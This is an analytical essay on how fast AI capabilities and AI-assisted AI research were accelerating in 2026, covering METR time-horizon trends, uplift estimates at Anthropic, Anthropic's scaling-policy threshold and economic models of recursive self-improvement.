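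The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had originally estimated a doubling every seven months. At that pace, one hour would have become about seven by November 2026 and reached 27 only at the end of 2027. The longest horizon is therefore roughly 13 months ahead of the original trend, although the latest figure comes from a new set of harder tasks.

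Analysts disagree about the size of the acceleration. Epoch AI finds that progress in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, whereas *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, describes the pace as having doubled. The post also predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet.

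The most striking single step came in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The size of this jump depends on whether the earlier trend was exponential or linear. The time horizon had risen from one hour in March 2025 to five hours eight months later. If that growth was exponential, it doubled every 3.4 months, and the step to 12 hours would have taken 4.3 months. It took two and a half, so the jump was just under two months. If the growth was linear, at half an hour per month, the extra seven hours would have taken 14 months, so the jump was almost a year.

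The exponential trend fits better, but the example shows that the size of a jump depends heavily on the scale. Measured in hours, Opus 4.6 added more to the time horizon than all earlier AI combined, but that isn't a reasonable measure of its gain in intelligence. Nguyen and Fithian identified another problem with the scale. They estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Growing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than growing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress in the years after GPT-4 look less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, because the best horizons were already longer than 30 minutes by then.

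By early 2026, models could also do nearly all of METR's old tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no improvement on Opus 4.5, and the high end more than a year of progress at once. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to her original guess. Since a rise from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would be far slower than the pace METR reports, either the 12-hour estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length.

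The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

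### Models that stay inside the laboratories

Both series date models by public release, but laboratories use some models long before that and never release others. If scores rise 14 points a year, a laboratory that holds back its best model for six months is 7 points ahead of the public record. If it then shortens the delay, the public series rises faster even though research has not sped up. Fable 5.2's lead over the trend is small enough that a shorter delay could explain it.

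Anthropic's own index, the AECI, has shown signs of a jump. Todd reports that Claude Mythos gained about six months of progress in two months on that index, a jump of four months. Outside estimates put the model roughly on trend on Epoch's index, but a reader objected that those estimates were only conversions of Anthropic's figures. Todd thought the most likely explanation was chance or an unusually large training run. A larger run brings future progress forward, so it should produce a jump without a lasting change in the rate of progress.

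METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes AECI scores for unreleased models, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the published points and found that they fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but with so few points, a jump combined with a steeper slope is hard to rule out.

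### The mathematical results of 2026

Before 2026, few people would have called that year's AI results in mathematics steady progress. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI.

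However, a theorem is either proved or unproved, so even a smooth rise in ability produces sudden results. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a problem at each attempt, its developer runs 1,000 attempts a year, and the chance per attempt grows tenfold each year. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1% in the first year, 10% in the second, 63% in the third and more than 99% in the fourth. An observer who sees only whether the problem has been solved would probably see no progress for two years and then a solution in the third or fourth.

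We can't apply AI Impacts' formula to the fame of solved problems, because fame has no units and no earlier trend. But weaker versions of the same ability did come first. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. By the time of the Riemann proof, AI was already an ordinary tool for many mathematicians. The ECI also shows no leap in 2026 to match the headlines. Brute computing power is a poor explanation, at least for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Terence Tao thought a blind search was highly unlikely to find.

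The results therefore look more like a rising ability crossing thresholds than like a jump. But this should not fully reassure the continuity camp, because only six months separated the first of the three results from the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody could have used the ECI to predict the month in which each theorem would be proved. If taking control of a company's servers or designing a weapon has a similar threshold, the world could change suddenly after a perfectly smooth rise in the index.

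### Has AI reached Davidson's starting line?

Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. A 27-hour time horizon doesn't show that AI has passed this point, even though most jobs consist of much shorter tasks. METR's horizon applies to well-defined software tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6 managed tasks of only about an hour.

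Work without a clear right answer is harder for the models. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Epoch's finding that the measures on which progress sped up in 2024 mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train on the results. A fourth index, built from a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

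Figures from inside the laboratories support the same conclusion. The gap Naam describes between benchmarks and real work implies that in September 2026, AI could complete, with an 80% success rate, only research tasks that take a human about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also discusses replies to this, including that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of both.

Direct tests of AI on paid work have given very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval test of September 2025, experts rated the best model's output as at least as good as a professional's on just under half of a set of tasks from 44 occupations. A month later, in the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of 240 freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. Each GDPval task is self-contained and comes with instructions and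 files, while a freelance project can take days and combine many kinds of work. Both results are more than a year old, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, but the gap shows how much the result depends on whether we count tasks or whole projects. Davidson counts tasks, which favors the higher figure.

Davidson also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the work. Earlier in 2026, Todd estimated that the world's computing power could run the equivalent of about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities. At $50 an hour, which Todd gives as typical American white-collar pay, they would earn about $10 trillion a year. That equals the value of Davidson's 20%, but only if no chips are used for training or anything else. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. If it also needs five times the computing power, the number of workers falls to 20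 million and their pay to $2 trillion, about 4% of the world's wages. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so this limit is loosening.

AI has therefore probably not reached 20% of cognitive work. This conclusion rests more on limited computing power and on messy, hard-to-check tasks than on a lack of raw ability. Someone who counts only short, well-specified tasks could reasonably conclude that AI has already passed 20%. The share is surely higher in software, but software is a small part of the economy.

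## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The research check is whether uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a research team's output, rises gradually. Nobody can observe uplift directly, because that would require an identical laboratory working without AI. Researchers have instead counted lines of code, timed programmers, asked people for their own estimates and, most recently, examined Anthropic's internal records.

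### The code that AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work. Suppose people used to write all the code and Claude now writes 80% of it. If directing and checking Claude takes them as long as writing that 80% did, they save no time. If that takes no time at all, they finish the same code five times as fast.

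The volume of code is more informative. The amount each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent four years on those errors, so the fixes saved less time than the estimate suggests.

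Claude has also improved greatly at individual research tasks. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In a separate experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

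Judgment about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the comparison can show progress between models, but not that Claude has better judgment than researchers.

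Even a 52-fold gain on one task may matter little for research as a whole. If the task took up 5% of the working week, doing it instantly would make the researcher only about 5% more productive.

### From lines of code to uplift

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out how much research the eightfold increase in code is worth, in a note whose assumptions and conclusion some colleagues dispute. It starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

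*Y* = *C*<sup>*β*</sup> *N*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, and *N* is the amount of everything else researchers produce, such as plans and analyses. The exponent *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* is 0.5 and code increases eightfold while *N* stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83.

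The result depends heavily on *β*. Kwa set it to roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. Uplift would be 1.9 if *β* were 0.3 and 4.3 if it were 0.7.

It depends surprisingly little on how well code can substitute for other work. Cobb-Douglas fixes this substitutability, *σ*, at 1. Kwa also tried other values, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

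| Substitutability (*σ*) | Code per hour compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would leave them plenty of time for everything else. If code substitutes easily for other work, they will code nearly all day, and a much smaller gain per hour will produce the same increase. The two effects almost cancel, partly by luck, because the effect of *σ* on the estimate vanishes when code output rises about 7.4-fold, close to the eightfold increase that Anthropic reported.

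A more doubtful assumption is that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for their tasks. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up the writing of unimportant code more than important code, uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also produce tools they barely need, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

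Wordier code probably can't explain most of the recent increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when this increase began, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier. The calculation also leaves out help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.83. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

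That figure is for researchers, not for the pace of research. Experiments also need computing power, which doesn't increase because someone writes code faster. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggested that research progress is proportional to

(labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>

In this model, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires making them about 3.5 times as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card it released with its Mythos Preview model that AI was still "well short of" doubling the company's overall progress. Kwa's estimate is compatible with that statement.

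### What trials and surveys have found

Controlled trials compare how long people take with and without AI, which avoids the problem of valuing code. METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%) (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

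The trial is now mainly evidence about how well people judge their own productivity. Time horizons have grown so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. But people who had just done the work misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust later estimates of the same kind.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), which corresponds to an uplift of about 1.2. The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

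By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusals more likely. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

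METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found, but describes the data as only very weak evidence of how much larger. The reluctance to work without AI is informative too, though we can't convert it into a number, since some people may prefer an easier way to do the same amount of work.

Surveys can reach the people who dropped out of trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that tasks went 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The difference is plausible, because a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may save a day of programming but add little to the research.

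Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. This gradual rise is what the continuity camp expected. However, respondents gave all three figures at the same sitting, so the trend comes partly from memory and guesswork. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

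Anthropic's employees report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey, in the company's February risk report, for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

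Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would make Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely, and its author would radically shorten their forecasts if it were true. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that staff estimates had tripled by October, when respondents to informal Slack polls said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

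### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the strongest evidence so far, because it starts from how quickly the models improved rather than how busy the researchers were. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the details. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

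METR obtained scores for the unreleased models but did not test them itself. Brinsa notes that METR also had the dates on which the models became available to most employees. A series based on those dates avoids the distortion that changing release delays cause in public data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa adds that not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the pace as twice that of a year earlier, but METR compared it with the whole nineteen-month period.

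The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval for the factor of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The factor also depends on what METR assumes about the distribution of task difficulty when it calculates the index. Other assumptions give factors from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

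Including models from all developers lowers the factor to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The method may have understated Anthropic's progress before October 2025, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make them a poor basis for comparison.

The result also depends on whether the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, and that the new internal data raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. But two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same underlying models. They would then add less evidence than two separate models would.

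METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It guesses about 80% by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. This is a plausible way for faster coding to speed up research. The models can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, but researchers described "signs of life".

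Most of the evidence behind these judgments is secret. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

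METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it would like. That judgment deserves some weight, since METR kept control of its conclusions and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Still, METR notes that much of the secret evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not resolve the question. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. It disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

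The public figures make some acceleration at Anthropic likely and a factor of about 2 reasonable. They are much weaker evidence of how much of that acceleration is due to AI. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence supporting it.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic also uses a factor of 2 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. The policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup comes from AI doing that research, rather than from faster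 growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's own statements moved towards the threshold over the year:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| April | AI is "well short of" doubling the pace of progress. |
| August | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". |
| Early November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 has not met it, though this is uncertain. |
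| November 10 | Anthropic has met it, based on the models it expects. |

The public statement in August was more definite than the evidence behind it. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same risk report gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

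The last two entries are compatible, although they appear to conflict. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic assessed a single released model in the system card, but based its decision in the prospectus a day later on future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because either an expected or an observed doubling meets the condition.

Cotra had concluded a few days earlier that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the secret evidence. She takes METR's estimate of a doubled pace to meet one condition, and its finding that AI is the main reason to meet the other. This is a fair reading of METR's central estimates, though a factor of 1.3 would fall far short. The baselines also differ, because METR compared the recent pace with an average over nineteen months, while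 the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case the increase over its best earlier pace would be smaller.

The more important part of Cotra's argument concerns what a doubling implies for the researchers. A model can improve because its developer trains it with more computing power or because researchers find more efficient methods. METR is confident that computing power for training did not start to grow faster, so the whole acceleration must have come from better methods. Suppose these used to account for half of all progress. For the total to double while the other half grows as before, progress in methods has to become three times as fast:

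0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If better methods accounted for two-thirds of progress, a factor of 2.5 is enough. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2–3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, labor has to rise by the square of the increase in progress, which gives an uplift between 4 and 9. Cotra then accounts for the easiest discoveries coming first. Faster research uses these up sooner, so uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Her final estimate is roughly 10.

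She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the laboratory. Giving each researcher nine human colleagues would help much less, because people working in parallel have to coordinate and often wait for one another's results. Her figure is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but that agreement is weak support. METR considers the Slack polls very loose evidence, and the open-source developers in its 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

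### Computing power, hiring and training methods

Cotra's estimate would be much lower if Anthropic had also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR's finding about training does not rule this out, because a company can run more small experiments without growing its main training runs faster.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so. Researchers who produce ideas faster are of little use if the ideas have to wait for a computer. Suppose uplift is *u* and the company expands its research computing by the same factor beyond the earlier trend. In Greenblatt's formula, progress then speeds up by

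*u*<sup>0.55</sup> × *u*<sup>0.45</sup> = *u*

Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. This is roughly because the exponents imply that labor contributes 55% of the combined increase, measured in logarithms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

The extra computing power makes even more difference to the uplift that a doubled pace requires:

| Speed-up in finding better methods | Uplift needed if labor and computing matter equally and computing stays on trend | Uplift needed with Greenblatt's exponents and computing on trend | Uplift needed if computing rises along with uplift |
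|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 9 | 7.4 | 3 |

The last column is close to Kwa's estimates from lines of code and not far above METR's survey results. The middle columns require researcher productivity to be considerably higher than any measured outside Anthropic's own polls. This favors Tadepalli's account only slightly, because Kwa's figures date from the second quarter and the models have improved since.

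However, Anthropic may not have managed to expand its research computing, even though it had an incentive to. The company was short of computing power in the same months, and some of the short-term capacity it bought presumably had to go to customers. If research computing grew only a little faster than before, the required uplift lies between the values in the columns. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computing power its experiments use.

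The extra computing power may not be a rival cause either. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole acceleration, partly by making more experiments worthwhile. But separating the effect of computing power from AI's direct effect still matters for Anthropic's threshold, which excludes acceleration from computing power. It also matters for forecasts, because a company has to buy more computers before it can run more experiments.

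Hiring is another possible cause. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Only hiring beyond the earlier trend could explain the speedup, since Anthropic was also growing during the comparison period. Cotra doubts that any number of extra people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. She is probably right that hiring alone can't explain a doubling if experiments and coordination are bottlenecks, but hiring could still explain part of the speedup.

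Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in Epoch's public index, and the most serious alternative explanation for it is a new training method. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the boost from reasoning training that OpenAI had already gotten in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, it is a coincidence that it was about the same size as OpenAI's. The training explanation would also help explain why the factor drops to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI had already sped up during much of the comparison period.

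METR agrees that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. Either AI or a new training method could explain a steady doubled rate, since a new method could raise the pace once and keep it there. Progress at other companies would be better evidence. OpenAI and Google also use AI for much of their programming, so if AI is the main cause, their models should start improving faster again, even though they adopted reasoning training long ago. So far, the frontier as a whole shows only slight signs of a second acceleration.

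For the research check, these disputes mainly affect how long uplift has stayed modest. METR's trials are consistent with little or no benefit in 2025, and its survey respondents put their uplift at about 2 in March 2026. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's researchers may have reached only about 3 by October, which is still an intermediate value. If Cotra is right, they went from almost no uplift to about 10 in about 18 months. Either way, AI has been mediocre at improving AI for much longer than the month, or possibly an hour, that Yudkowsky suggested. But on Cotra's figures, the mediocre stage is already ending, well short of the several years that would be strong evidence of a slow takeoff.

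## Judging whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI has probably made research at Anthropic considerably faster. This could be a one-off gain, like the gain from better laboratory equipment, or the start of *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without faster growth in computing power or staff. Several models published in 2026 are designed to distinguish these possibilities, but most test a stricter version of self-sustaining acceleration, in which computing power and staff don't grow at all.

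### Three patterns of doubling times

Suppose the efficiency of AI software takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, however many there are. Efficiency grows 32-fold in about the first 40 months and another 32-fold in about the next 13.

If each doubling takes 20% longer instead, progress slows down, even though AI may be helping the whole time. After a one-off speed-up, the doubling time falls once and stays there:

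| Pattern | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | 4.5 years |
| One-off speed-up | 12, 6, 6, 6 | 5.5 years |
| Slowing progress | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 26 years |

The size of a speed-up is a poor guide to what follows, because after two doublings the one-off speed-up is ahead of the self-sustaining one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled compares one period with another, so it shows only one step. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

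### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for compounding. They start from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones, the economist who expects modest growth from AI. With constant exponents, which the paper itself does not assume, research progress is

*dA*/*dt* = *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

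- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when researchers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
- *dA*/*dt* is the rate at which *A* improves.
- *R* is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI that does research, and computing power for experiments.
- *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. It is lower if people duplicate one another's work.
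- *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>. If research effort stays constant, this rate falls as *A* rises, because the easiest discoveries come first. Growth can speed up only if better algorithms also raise research effort, which they do by making AI capable of doing more of the research.

Let *c* be the percentage by which capability rises when *A* rises by 1%, and *r* the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. A 1% rise in *A* then raises research effort by *rc* percent and the rate of improvement by *λrc* + 1 − *β* percent. For the growth rate to increase, the rate of improvement has to rise by more than 1%:

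*λrc* + 1 − *β* > 1, which is the same as (*λ*/*β*) × *r* × *c* > 1

The ratio *λ*/*β* is the *return to research*. Growth slows if this ratio times *rc* is below 1, is exponential if the product equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the next doubling time by 2<sup>*β* − *λrc*</sup>. With *β* = 1, a doubling time of 12 falls to 9.6 if *λrc* is about 1.32 and rises to 14.4 if *λrc* is about 0.74.

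The condition applies only to a particular moment, because all of these quantities can change. It also shows that I. J. Good's original argument was incomplete. An AI could do all the research and still not cause an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

### How strong the loop was in mid-2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from past growth. If the growth rate of efficiency, *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>, has been steady, then the return to research, *λ*/*β*, equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power for experiments, so the return is about 1.

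The ECI measures capability here, with each point counted as one unit of proportional growth. Across past models, multiplying training compute by 2.72 added about 6.5 points. If better algorithms help as much as more compute does, *c* is 6.5, and *r* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the speed-up to sustain itself. This means each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

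The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview. Taking both at face value gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold increase.

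Even 9% is generous, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and covers only people's output, whereas research effort also includes computing power. But 9% is an average over 16 points, so it would hide any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

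The result is sensitive to how fast efficiency has grown, and the paper lists very different estimates:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a return of 9% is already enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it grew fivefold while efficiency still tripled, the required return would rise to about 22%.

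### Whether METR's later evidence changes the result

The calibration predates METR's November assessment, which points to larger gains. The average staff estimate of uplift rose from 4 in March to 12 in October. Cotra's own estimate for October is about 10, and Kwa's for the second quarter is 2.5. Dividing the logarithm of each increase by the number of points gained over the same period gives a rough current return.

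The number of points Anthropic's models gained is also uncertain. They improved by about 29 points a year on the AECI, while the highest public score on Epoch's index rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026.

| Increase in uplift | Months | Return at 29 points a year | Return at 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 12 (staff estimates) | 7 | 6% | 9% |
| From 2.5 to 10 (Kwa, then Cotra) | 5.5 | 10% | 15% |

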